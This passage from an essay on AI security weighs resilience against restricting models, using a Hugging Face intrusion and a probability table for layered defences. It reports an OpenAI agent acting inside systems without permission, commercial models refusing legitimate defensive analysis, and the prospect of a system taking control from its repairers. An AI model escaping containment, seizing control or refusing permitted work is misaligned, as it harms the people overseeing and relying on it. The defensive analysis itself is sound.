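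Kapoor and Narayanan would rather help schools, hospitals and power companies defend themselves than restrict AI models, an approach they consider brittle. They estimate that openly available models are at most a few months behind the best private ones, so restrictions gain little time, and society would be unprepared when they failed. They admit that the transition won't be smooth by default and that the US government has invested little in resilience so far.

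Hugging Face's experience supports them in one respect. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that it used AI to detect the intrusion and to reconstruct more than 17,000 events in hours instead of days. Commercial models refused to help with the analysis because their safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker, so the company used an openly available model. A strict ban might have prevented this.

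Their essay, however, is about people who misuse AI rather than AI that acts without permission. Defenders know their own systems better than attackers do, but this helps less against an agent that already works inside those systems, as OpenAI's did. Developers also use AI to monitor AI, so the two systems may share blind spots.

### Would lessons from small incidents be enough?

Defenders learn from small incidents how to stop the kind of system that caused them, but a much more capable system may not fail in the same places. In several of its cases, AISI judged that "the margin between failure and success was narrow" and depended on people being alert. It doubted that such alertness would reliably stop a more capable agent. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) likewise reports that researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent a repeat.

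OpenAI's answer is to use several independent defences, so that an agent has to get past all of them. Arithmetic shows the strength and weakness of this approach. Suppose three defences each have the same chance of stopping an attempt, and agents make 100 independent attempts.

| Chance that each defence stops an attempt | Chance that one attempt succeeds | Chance that at least one of 100 succeeds |
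|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.0001% | 0.01% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 10% |
| 80% | 0.8% | 55% |
| 50% | 12.5% | nearly 100% |

If AI improved enough to cut each defence's success rate from 90 to 80 percent, a break-in would go from unlikely to more likely than not, even though no single defence had collapsed. The record beforehand would consist mostly of failed attempts. The change could be sharper if the defences shared a weakness. The risk could also fall, because defenders improve too, and each incident may push those rates back up.

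Whether that race stays winnable depends on whether people could recover from a first serious failure. Hugging Face could rebuild its servers, and OpenAI could still shut down the model and lock away its files. Recovery was possible, as it was after the early internet's worms, because the people who had to repair the damage kept control of the machines. If a system could take that control away, they would not get a second attempt, and practice against weaker systems would help only if it had already made the defences strong enough.
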